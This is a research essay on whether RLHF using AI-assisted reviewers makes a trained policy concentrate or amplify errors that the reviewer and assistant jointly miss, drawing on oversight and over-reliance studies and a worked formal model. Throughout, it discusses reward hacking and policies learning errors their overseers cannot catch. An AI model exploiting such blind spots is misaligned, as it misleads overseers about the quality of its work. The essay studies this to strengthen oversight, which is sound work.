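# Whether training against AI-assisted reviewers selects for errors they cannot see

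## How feedback from AI-assisted reviewers trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Developers adopted it because they cannot write a formula for most of what they want from such a model, such as a clear explanation or a program that does its job safely, but people can often recognise these things when they see them. RLHF turns these judgements into a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method and newer related methods, including training on another AI's judgements and training on answers that a program can check automatically. Human feedback matters most for work that a program cannot check, because other work does not need a reviewer.

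Because outputs have grown longer and harder to assess, some developers now give the reviewer an AI assistant that points out flaws, finds evidence or offers its own verdict. The assistant should help the reviewer catch more errors, but together they will still miss some, and training then rewards the model for outputs that contain those errors. It is an open question whether many rounds of training simply leave these errors in place while removing the others, or make them more common.

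### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Before this training starts, the policy has already learned from a large body of text and, usually, from human-written examples of good answers. Developers give it a prompt and have it write several answers. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

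A person then reviews the answers. In most pipelines, the reviewer compares two answers, since picking the better one is easier than grading either one consistently. The InstructGPT contractors did this without an AI assistant. An assisted reviewer also sees an AI's comments on the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, gave contractors at OpenAI a code-review form that already contained an AI critic's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit or delete before adding their own. The person and the assistant together are the *team*, and training uses the team's verdict.

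The next step exists because of cost. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can give. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the modern form of the method, they were working on simulated robots and Atari games, where a system may need thousands of hours of practice. Their answer was to train a second network to predict the human's choices and let that network do most of the judging. This is the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers, the chance it assigns to a reviewer preferring A is

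1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

In the last step the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers like the ones that scored well. The reward model stands in for the reviewer here. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of which carried human labels. Left to itself the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The policy then maximises

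average reward − τ × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the policy and the starting model spread their probability over possible answers, and τ sets how much that difference costs. Developers can then go round again with fresh answers, fresh reviews and a new reward model.

### One coding task through the loop

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code converted the requested path to its full form and checked whether the result started with "/safedir". This check is flawed because it also accepts files in a folder named /safedir_old. The critic, a model based on GPT-4, flagged the line, citing similarly named folders and symbolic links (disk entries that redirect to another location).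 It recommended using commonpath, a function that compares whole folder names, or some more robust method.

OpenAI's example stops there, so what follows is hypothetical. Suppose the policy had also written a version that uses commonpath. The reviewer reads the critic's comment, sees that this version follows the advice, and prefers it. The reward model learns to score commonpath above the text-prefix check. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy use commonpath more often, including on prompts that no reviewer saw. In this case, training fixes a real security flaw, as its designers intended.

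The commonpath version also has a security flaw. Python's usual function for producing a full path does not follow symbolic links, and commonpath only compares text. Someone who can place a link inside /safedir that points to a password file can still read that file. A safer version would resolve links before comparing paths. The critic did mention links, so a careful reviewer might notice that the recommended function addresses only half of the warning, though a hurried one might well miss this.

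The team was still right to prefer commonpath to the prefix check. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only the better of the available answers, and that a model can learn from a well-judged pair even when both answers are wrong. But if the team compares the link-resolving version with the commonpath version and rates them equal, or prefers the shorter one, the reward gives the policy no incentive to fix the remaining hole.

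### What is right, what the team approves, and what the reward model predicts

The argument depends on distinguishing whether an output is right, whether the team approves it, and what score the reward model predicts for it. In the example, an output is right if the function refuses every file outside the folder. A ground-truth check determines this using a test of correctness that the policy does not train on, such as a reference answer or a review by an expert with no time limit. The commonpath version is wrong, but the team approves it and the reward model gives it a high score.

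A *miss* is a wrong output that the team accepts, and the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Many papers call this the false-positive rate, because they use "positive" to mean "accepted". A *false alarm* is a right output that the team rejects. This would happen if the critic raised a spurious objection to the link-resolving version and the reviewer believed it. These definitions are a slight simplification, because real pipelines mostly collect comparisons. In a comparison, the equivalent of a miss is a wrong answer that ranks as high as a right one would.

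Reward can diverge from correctness in two ways. The reward model may predict the team's verdicts badly, or it may predict them well when the verdicts themselves are mistaken. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from, and explicitly leaves out the separate problem of mismatch between those labels and what people actually intend. The usual repairs to a reward model, such as more comparisons or fresh ones from the current policy, address poor prediction but do little about mistaken verdicts, because even a reward model that predicted the verdicts perfectly would reproduce all the team's misses.

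The kind of mistake reviewers make also matters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This is reasonable for slips of attention, which tend to average out over thousands of comparisons. But a reviewer who never thinks about symbolic links makes the same mistake every time, so it doesn't average out, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. If the assistant also overlooks symbolic links, or mentions the problem in a way the reviewer passes over, this kind of error belongs to the team's *joint blind spot*, the kinds of error that the team usually accepts.

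*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that whatever fools reviewers in training is likely to fool them again in evaluation. Reward models learn from human approval, and developers often judge the finished policy by human approval too.

### Goodhart's law and approval

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, in a passage on monetary policy that Lambert quotes in *Over Optimization*, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The regularity here is that outputs which pass review are mostly right. Before training, passing the team's review is reasonably good evidence that a function is safe, because nothing has yet pushed the policy towards passing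 that review. Training raises the chance of approval by any available route, and writing correct code is only one of them. Gaining reward through faults in the reward signal, instead of by doing the task better, is called *reward hacking*.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which true reward strictly falls as measured reward rises, and calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law. In milder cases the policy improves, but by less than the measure suggests. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. A policy that has learned to make errors the team cannot see will still score well on new examples if the same team judges them, so holding back some test prompts offers no protection.

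### Why developers add assistants

Reviewers are given AI assistants to make their approval a better guide to whether work is correct. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that people struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model trained on their evaluations may learn to produce work that looks good but contains "errors we systematically fail to notice". It proposed an assistant that points out flaws, explains what is going on and answers the reviewer's questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests more generally that if people and models make different mistakes, their combined judgement could be better than either alone. Whether it is better depends on which errors both miss.

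Evidence that assisted reviewers catch more errors does not by itself show that a policy trained on their feedback will make fewer. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one policy with assisted reviewers and another with unassisted ones, then compare the code each writes. That was too expensive, so they assumed that better bug-catching would lead to a better policy. They also warned that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a consistent new bias in the labels could make training worse.

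It is also unclear to outsiders how widely developers use this kind of loop. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to build critics into its labelling pipeline, but that describes a plan more than established use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors) in production. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown.

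### The hypothesis: concentration or amplification

The worry that training favours unseen errors covers two claims, and they call for different evidence.

*Concentration* means that errors in the joint blind spot become a larger share of the errors that remain. *Amplification* means that the policy makes such errors more often across all its outputs. Both terms compare the policy before and after training, on the same tasks and with the same blind spot. The invented figures below show how one can occur without the other. They cover 1,000 outputs and assume, for simplicity, that the team accepts every error inside its blind spot, rejects every error outside it, and raises no false alarms.

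| Policy | Errors the team catches | Errors the team misses | Missed share of all errors | Outputs approved | Outputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 240 | 60 | 20% | 760 | 700 |
| Concentration only | 40 | 60 | 60% | 960 | 900 |
| Concentration and amplification | 40 | 90 | 69% | 960 | 870 |
| Amplification severe enough to lower quality | 10 | 340 | 97% | 990 | 650 |

Concentration alone is compatible with a much better model. In the "concentration only" row, the policy makes a third as many errors as before, and the number of undetected errors is unchanged. We should expect something like this, since feedback that exposes one kind of error and hides another should mostly remove the kind it exposes. This is a problem for anyone who relies on later review by the same team, because an error that survives is now much harder for that team to find.

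Amplification is a stronger claim than concentration because it takes more than removing visible errors. The policy has to move towards wrong answers that reviewers approve, perhaps because they are easier to produce than right ones or score higher. In the coding example, concentration would mean that the symbolic-link hole persists while other security bugs disappear. Amplification would mean that the trained policy leaves the hole open more often than the untrained one did.

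The team's verdicts are not enough to distinguish these cases, which would require a ground-truth check. The "concentration only" policy and the one that also shows amplification both earn 960 approvals out of 1,000, although one makes 30 more errors than the other. The worst policy in the table has the highest approval rate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute about AI agents that carry out safety research, argues that optimising for human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper infers this from how training works rather than measuring it, and it considers human reviewers in general, not reviewers using a particular AI assistant. Adding an assistant changes which errors reviewers tend to miss, and therefore which errors training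 might favour. Assisted reviewers could miss fewer errors overall than unassisted ones, even if the missed errors became a growing share of the total. Testing whether the assistant helped would require comparing two trained policies, as McAleese and colleagues wanted to do. A comparison of a single policy before and after training against the assisted reviewers would be needed to test whether that training moved errors into their blind spot.

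## What a reviewer and an AI assistant miss together

The errors a team misses depend partly on what the reviewer and the assistant each overlook, and partly on how the assistant changes the reviewer's behavior. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people with an AI assistant to judge a fixed set of items, such as summaries, code, factual claims, court files or X-rays. These experiments do not train a policy on the verdicts, so they show what teams miss before training has had any effect.

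### How a wrong output gets past the team

The file-opening function that uses commonpath is still vulnerable to symbolic links. The team accepts it if the assistant doesn't mention links and the reviewer doesn't think of them. The team also accepts it if the assistant warns about links but the reviewer dismisses the warning, perhaps because the last few were trivial. A more thorough assistant would help in the first case but not the second.

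Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put both routes into one equation. They were studying software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader, but the equation fits any assisted reviewer:

team miss rate = a × s + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the assistant's miss rate, s is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong output when the assistant has not flagged the error, and d is the same chance when it has.

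Their worked example uses invented figures of a realistic size. In it, 90% of cancers are easy to see and the rest are difficult. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Among cancers the software has not marked, readers miss 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones. Among those it has marked, they miss 14% and 40%, respectively. Overall, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers, and the software had marked about three quarters of those. Cutting the software's miss rate on easy cancers by 90% lowers the total only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would leave 16.6%, because readers would still miss marked cancers at the same rates.

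*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how US agencies check food-benefit payments, with separate settings for the chance that the AI flags a detectable error and the chance that a person corrects a flagged one. With both set to 80%, 20% of detectable errors get through unflagged and another 16% get through after being flagged. Lowering either setting to 60% worsens the results by a similar amount. Raising the AI's setting to 100% still leaves the types of error that the simulation treats as invisible to the AI.

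Healthy scepticism of an AI can also lead reviewers to dismiss its correct flags. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. But second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

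### When the assistant changes the reviewer's mind

The value of s can be higher than the reviewer's miss rate when working alone. A reviewer who would have asked about symbolic links may drop the question after the assistant marks the function as safe, or may search less carefully because the assistant flagged no problems.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, found signs that people may be more likely to miss a cancer when they use detection software that has failed to mark it. Twenty film readers judged 60 sets of breast X-rays with the software's marks, and 19 others judged the same sets without them. The researchers chose 30 sets that showed cancer, including 20 in which the software had failed to mark the right place. Readers with the software found fewer cancers than readers without it, and the gap was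 widest where the software had failed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, report that readers made the right call on those cancers 21% of the time with the software and 46% without it. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers.

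Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the same five radiologists with and without AI, on 90 chest X-rays. The experimenters made up the AI results, which wrongly labelled four cancers "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the results were presented. Five readers and four cancers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the radiologists were clearly abandoning judgements they had earlier got right.

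Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside simulated AI suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The gap between the two figures for each group includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

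Researchers call this problem *over-reliance*. In the strict sense, reviewers over-rely on an assistant when they do worse with it than without it on the items it gets wrong.

### The joint miss rate of two judges

A useful benchmark is a team of two judges who assess each output separately and accept it only if both agree to accept it. Suppose the judges have miss rates p₁ and p₂. For each wrong output, let M₁ be 1 if the first judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ likewise for the second. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both judges accept, so its average over wrong outputs is the joint miss rate.

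The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. The error correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)) for quantities that are always 0 or 1. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the reviewer misses 10% of wrong outputs and the assistant misses 5%, they both miss 0.5% when their errors are independent (r = 0). A correlation of 0.1 more than doubles this to 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 2.5%. The joint rate can never exceed the assistant's own miss rate of 5%. It reaches 5% when the reviewer misses everything the assistant misses, and r is then about 0.69, the highest value these miss rates allow.

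Two judges can have correlated errors without seeing each other's work. Strigini and colleagues trace the correlation to differences in difficulty. If the items that are hard for one judge are also hard for the other, they will both miss the same items more often than they would by chance. Suppose that one wrong output in twenty has a subtle flaw like the symbolic-link hole. The reviewer misses 86% of these and the assistant 81%, while they miss 6% and 1% of all other errors. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. But even if their misses are independent within each group, they now both miss 3.5% of wrong outputs, seven times the rate for fully independent errors. Nearly all the joint misses are subtle flaws, and both judges accept 70% of those, which can't be inferred from their overall miss rates.

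People and AI reviewers often notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares their comments on files that tell coding agents how to behave. AI reviewers focused on issues such as formatting and broken references, while people more often pointed out what was missing, untrue or unnecessary. Three AI products together reproduced only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This suggests that a person and an AI could complement each other well on such files. But the benchmark includes only concerns that people raised, so it cannot give the joint miss rate, which depends on the problems that both overlooked.

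The benchmark also leaves out any effect of the assistant on the reviewer. In the equation of Strigini and colleagues, it covers only the product a × s, with s unchanged by the assistant and d set to zero. Even a team with well-matched skills can miss many errors if the reviewer dismisses a small share of correct flags. If that share is 5% (d = 0.05), an assistant that flags 95% of errors leaves another 4.75% of wrong outputs accepted, more than nine times the independent joint rate of 0.5%.

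### Early experiments with AI critics

The experiments that made AI critics look promising measured how many flaws people found with AI help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen, and found about 50% more with the critiques.

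Assisted labellers might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The share of critiques that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed. The assistant therefore helped, but assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

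The researchers trained a single model to write both summaries and critiques so that the critic would have access to anything the summariser could recognise. But when they compared the model's critiques with its yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer was flawed, they found signs that it could detect some bad answers without being able to name the problem. Larger models did not clearly close this gap. An assistant can therefore fail to warn a reviewer about an answer even when the model behind it has some information that the answer is bad.

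McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code in 2024. They wanted code with known bugs to train their critic, CriticGPT, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

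CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than unassisted contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They mainly filtered its comments, deleting them more often than they added their own, and the teams reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. If people catch few errors that the critic misses, the team will miss nearly the same errors as the critic, plus any that the critic correctly flags but the contractors delete from the review.

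The critic also found serious flaws in training data that human reviewers had approved. McAleese and colleagues ran an early version on ChatGPT training answers, mostly non-code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

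### Whether human ratings leave gaps in the critic

CriticGPT was also trained on human ratings, so it could miss some of the same errors people miss. A rater can reward a warning for being correct only if they recognise that it is. If the warning concerns an obscure library, the rater may think it is made up and mark it down, which would train the critic to omit such warnings. And if the rater and all the critiques being rated miss the same flaw, the ratings won't train the critic to find it.

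McAleese and colleagues anticipated both problems and inserted bugs to address them. A rater who already knows about a bug can easily tell which critique found it. This helped. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests.

But contractors can insert only the kinds of bug they can think of. After reinforcement learning, the critic omitted many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. On bugs from ordinary ChatGPT use, its critiques could even be less comprehensive than the standard ChatGPT model's, until the researchers added a search procedure that made them longer. The researchers think this was partly because the critic had become more cautious and partly because ChatGPT had been trained with more compute, so the choice of bugs is not the only explanation.

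Their main tests could not settle the question, because contractors had inserted or already caught every bug in them. A smaller experiment on competition programming came closer, because a test suite could show which programs were correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct program and a faulty one, without running either. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The critic's limited effort may explain this more than its training does, since the researchers had to sample many programs to find a correct one, while the critic got only one attempt at critiquing each.

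Human ratings plausibly leave a critic weakest where people cannot judge its warnings, and the omitted error types suggest that they do. A direct test would compare how well a critic trained on human ratings and one trained on bugs confirmed by a program catch errors that people usually miss. McAleese and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### Showing reviewers a verdict or only the evidence

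An assistant does not have to give an opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an assistant should show crowd workers who checked facts for Google DeepMind. The workers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

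The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same model family as the system whose sentences it checked, though the experiment did not vary this. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the usable runs as its confidence.

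On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unassisted workers 75.1%. People did better only where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted workers 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either achieved alone.

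Jain and colleagues then tested ten conditions, each with its own group of workers. One group had no assistance, and the other nine each saw a different display. Some saw only search results, with or without selected quotations. Others also saw some combination of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and one group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The figures below show how often individual workers were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

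| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |

Quotations and search results without the AI's opinion were the only display that helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers most on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but roughly halved their odds of a correct answer on the others, so the two effects almost cancelled out. The opposing arguments caused no over-reliance but did not help either, perhaps because workers ignored the long text.

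Quotations may be safer because they can remain useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The worker still has to draw a conclusion, and may draw a better one. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on it despite warnings in several places on the display that it could be mistaken. In a separate test, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

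These percentages count accepted falsehoods and rejected truths together, so they are not miss rates. A display that made workers more suspicious of every sentence could lower the miss rate without raising accuracy, and the reverse is also possible.

By a later round, workers had more practice, and unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered it to 70.0%.

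Practice may also have contributed to the study's best result, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when majority votes from workers with quotations decided the uncertain sentences, compared with 89.3% when the workers were unassisted. The unassisted votes came from the first round, while the later assisted group was open to people who had already taken part. In the last round, when assisted and unassisted groups ran at the same time, accuracy was 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without. That comparison is probably more relevant to developers whose contractors review outputs for months.

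### Reliance on wrong recommendations in court files

AI assistance may help reviewers of long documents more, since they spend much of their effort finding the relevant passage. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases from Los Angeles in which a court had ruled for the creditor without a trial. Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, gave a recommendation on whether a case met each of seven legal requirements and linked its explanation to passages in the filings.

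In a study by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after training, with or without an AI assistant. Assisted students were 6.0% more accurate in relative terms and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted students judged correctly. The gains from following good recommendations outweighed these losses.

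Fewer false alarms accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, and the miss rate varied widely with the type of defect. Assisted students missed 6% of the cases in which the creditor asked for more than its original complaint allowed, while unassisted students missed 39%. For defects in the debtor's address, assisted students missed 37% and unassisted students 32%, a difference of a single case. Both groups missed half of the defects in the chain of ownership of the debt. There were only six of these, so the figure is rough, but it was the assisted students' highest miss rate for any requirement. Training a policy on their verdicts would therefore penalize that kind of defect the least.

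## Why optimizing for approval favours undetected errors

A weak penalty on one kind of error does not by itself make that error more common. But a policy always produces some answer, so when training makes one kind of answer rarer, others must become more common. Some of these may contain errors that the AI-assisted reviewers accept.

Suppose a policy attempts a hard version of the file-opening task (the figures here are invented). 10% of its functions are correct. Another 70% have an obvious error, such as no check on the path, and 15% have a subtle error that the assistant can expose, like the text-prefix check that lets in /safedir_old. The last 5% have an error in the joint blind spot, which neither the reviewer nor the assistant notices, like the symbolic-link hole.

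| Kind of output | Share before training | Approval by the reviewer alone | Approval by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Obvious error | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Subtle error the assistant exposes | 15% | 90% | 20% |
| Jointly missed error | 5% | 90% | 90% |

### Discarding rejected outputs

A developer can use these verdicts without training anything, by discarding whatever the team rejects. Of 1,000 outputs, the team keeps 95 correct ones, 140 obvious errors, 30 subtle errors and 45 jointly missed errors. Each kind of error survives in proportion to its frequency times its miss rate. Discarding outputs only concentrates the jointly missed errors, which rise from 5.6% of all errors to 20.9% of the errors kept, even though their number falls from 50 to 45.

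The person who receives the answers may still be worse off in one respect. If the developer has the policy retry until an answer passes, every request ends in an approved answer, but 14.5% of those answers contain a jointly missed error and only 30.6% are correct, however many attempts are allowed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar ceiling for programs checked by automatic tests, where more computing cannot make up for wrong programs that pass.

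Filtering also becomes training if the developer fine-tunes the policy on the surviving outputs. A policy that learned to reproduce those outputs exactly would amplify jointly missed errors, making them 14.5% of the time instead of 5%.

### How training changes the mix of outputs

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has an exact ideal result. Let b be the cost of each unit of drift, which the training objective in the first section called τ. Then

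new frequency = old frequency × exp(approval / b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new frequencies add up to 100%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it applies equally to rewards from human preferences and rewards from automatic checks.

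The exponential comes from the drift penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one kind of output to another gains nothing, so the change in the penalty must exactly cancel any change in approval. The change in the penalty depends on the logarithm of how much each kind has already grown or shrunk, so a fixed difference in approval produces a fixed ratio between their growth factors. With b = 0.25, an output with 90% approval has a growth factor 16.4 times that of an output with 20% approval. Raising approval from 90% to 95% multiplies the growth factor by only 1.2.

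So training at this strength strongly favours outputs the team accepts over those it rejects, but it barely favours correct outputs over errors that the team nearly always accepts. If the team approves both at exactly the same rate, training favours neither. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that outputs with the same reward keep their starting proportions under this kind of training.

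Applying the formula to the hard task, and to an easier one with the same mix of errors, gives the following results.

| Policy | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors the assistant exposes | Jointly missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, before training | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Hard task, trained on the reviewer alone | 33.5% | 11.7% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Hard task, trained on the team | 54.6% | 19.0% | 4.1% | 22.3% |
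| Easier task, before training | 64% | 28% | 6% | 2% |
| Easier task, trained on the reviewer alone | 89.0% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Easier task, trained on the team | 95.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The assistant clearly helps on the hard task, raising final accuracy from 33.5% to 54.6% and nearly eliminating the subtle errors it can expose. But errors that both the reviewer and the assistant miss end at 22.3%, compared with 13.7% when the reviewer works alone and 5% before training.

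The assistant increases the share of jointly missed errors by reducing the share of subtle errors, without giving the policy more incentive to produce jointly missed ones. Without the assistant, subtle errors make up 41.1% of the trained policy's outputs. With it, most of that share is redistributed among the other kinds of output in proportion to their existing shares. Correct outputs gain the most because they already had the largest share, but the ratio of correct outputs to jointly missed errors stays at about 2.4 to 1.

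The comparison uses the same b for both policies, and the assisted policy drifts somewhat further from its starting point. But even if both drift equally far, the assisted policy still ends with 20.5% jointly missed errors.

Real training will not follow these numbers closely. The formula describes the best policy for a fixed reward, and a training run may stop well short of it. The example also uses the chance of approval as the reward, but a reward model trained on comparisons uses its own scale, so a value of b from one pipeline means little in another. The formula also leaves out how changing one kind of output can change others in a neural network. Learning to avoid one security flaw might teach the network to avoid a related one that nobody flagged.

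### Why hard tasks leave more room for harm

On the easier task, jointly missed errors rise from 2% to only 2.4%. If the policy had started at 82% correct, again with the same mix of errors, they would have fallen from 1% to 0.98%. There are few visible errors to replace, and correct answers replace nearly all of them.

Training therefore cannot raise the ratio of jointly missed errors to correct outputs as long as the team approves correct outputs at least as often as those errors. The hard task starts with 5 such errors for every 10 correct outputs, so they can make up at most a third of all outputs, even if training removes every other error. On the easier task, the starting ratio is 2 to 64, so the limit is 3%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments with AI judges, where policies exploited the judges only on hard prompts.

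Accuracy also limits how misleading approval can be. The team approves an output either because it is right and the team raises no false alarm, or because it is wrong and the team misses the error:

approval = accuracy × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − accuracy) × miss rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, start from an equivalent equation. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

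approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × miss rate − accuracy × false-alarm rate

The first term on the right is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Approval can exceed accuracy by up to 90 points when accuracy is 10%, but by at most 10 points when accuracy is 90%, even if the team approves every wrong output.

A small gap between approval rate and accuracy is weak evidence that reviewers miss few errors, because false alarms can offset missed errors. At 90% accuracy, a 5% false-alarm rate exactly offsets a 45% miss rate. A steady gap can also mislead. On the hard task, the assisted team's gap barely changes during training, from 21 to 22 points, while jointly missed errors more than quadruple, replacing other errors that the team used to let through.

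### Whether a second checker leaves errors less room

There is a good argument that assistance should reduce the problem. With an assistant, a flaw has to get past two checkers instead of one. If the two notice different things, few flaws will get past both, so the policy has less to exploit.

The example supports this for total errors. After training on the reviewer alone, 51.7% of all outputs are wrong but approved, compared with 24.7% after training on the reviewer and assistant together. The benefit is larger if their errors are less correlated. Suppose both initially missed errors in only 0.5% of outputs, and the assistant could expose the errors in the other 19.5% that the reviewer tends to miss. Training would then increase the share of outputs with errors that both miss more than fivefold, to 2.8%, but 67.3% of outputs would be correct.

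Rad and colleagues support the argument mathematically by analysing GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Their basic model has no drift penalty and gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing. If the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If it passes wrong answers more often, they take over. Rad and colleagues observed the same switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, using automatic checks with artificial noise and no human reviewers.

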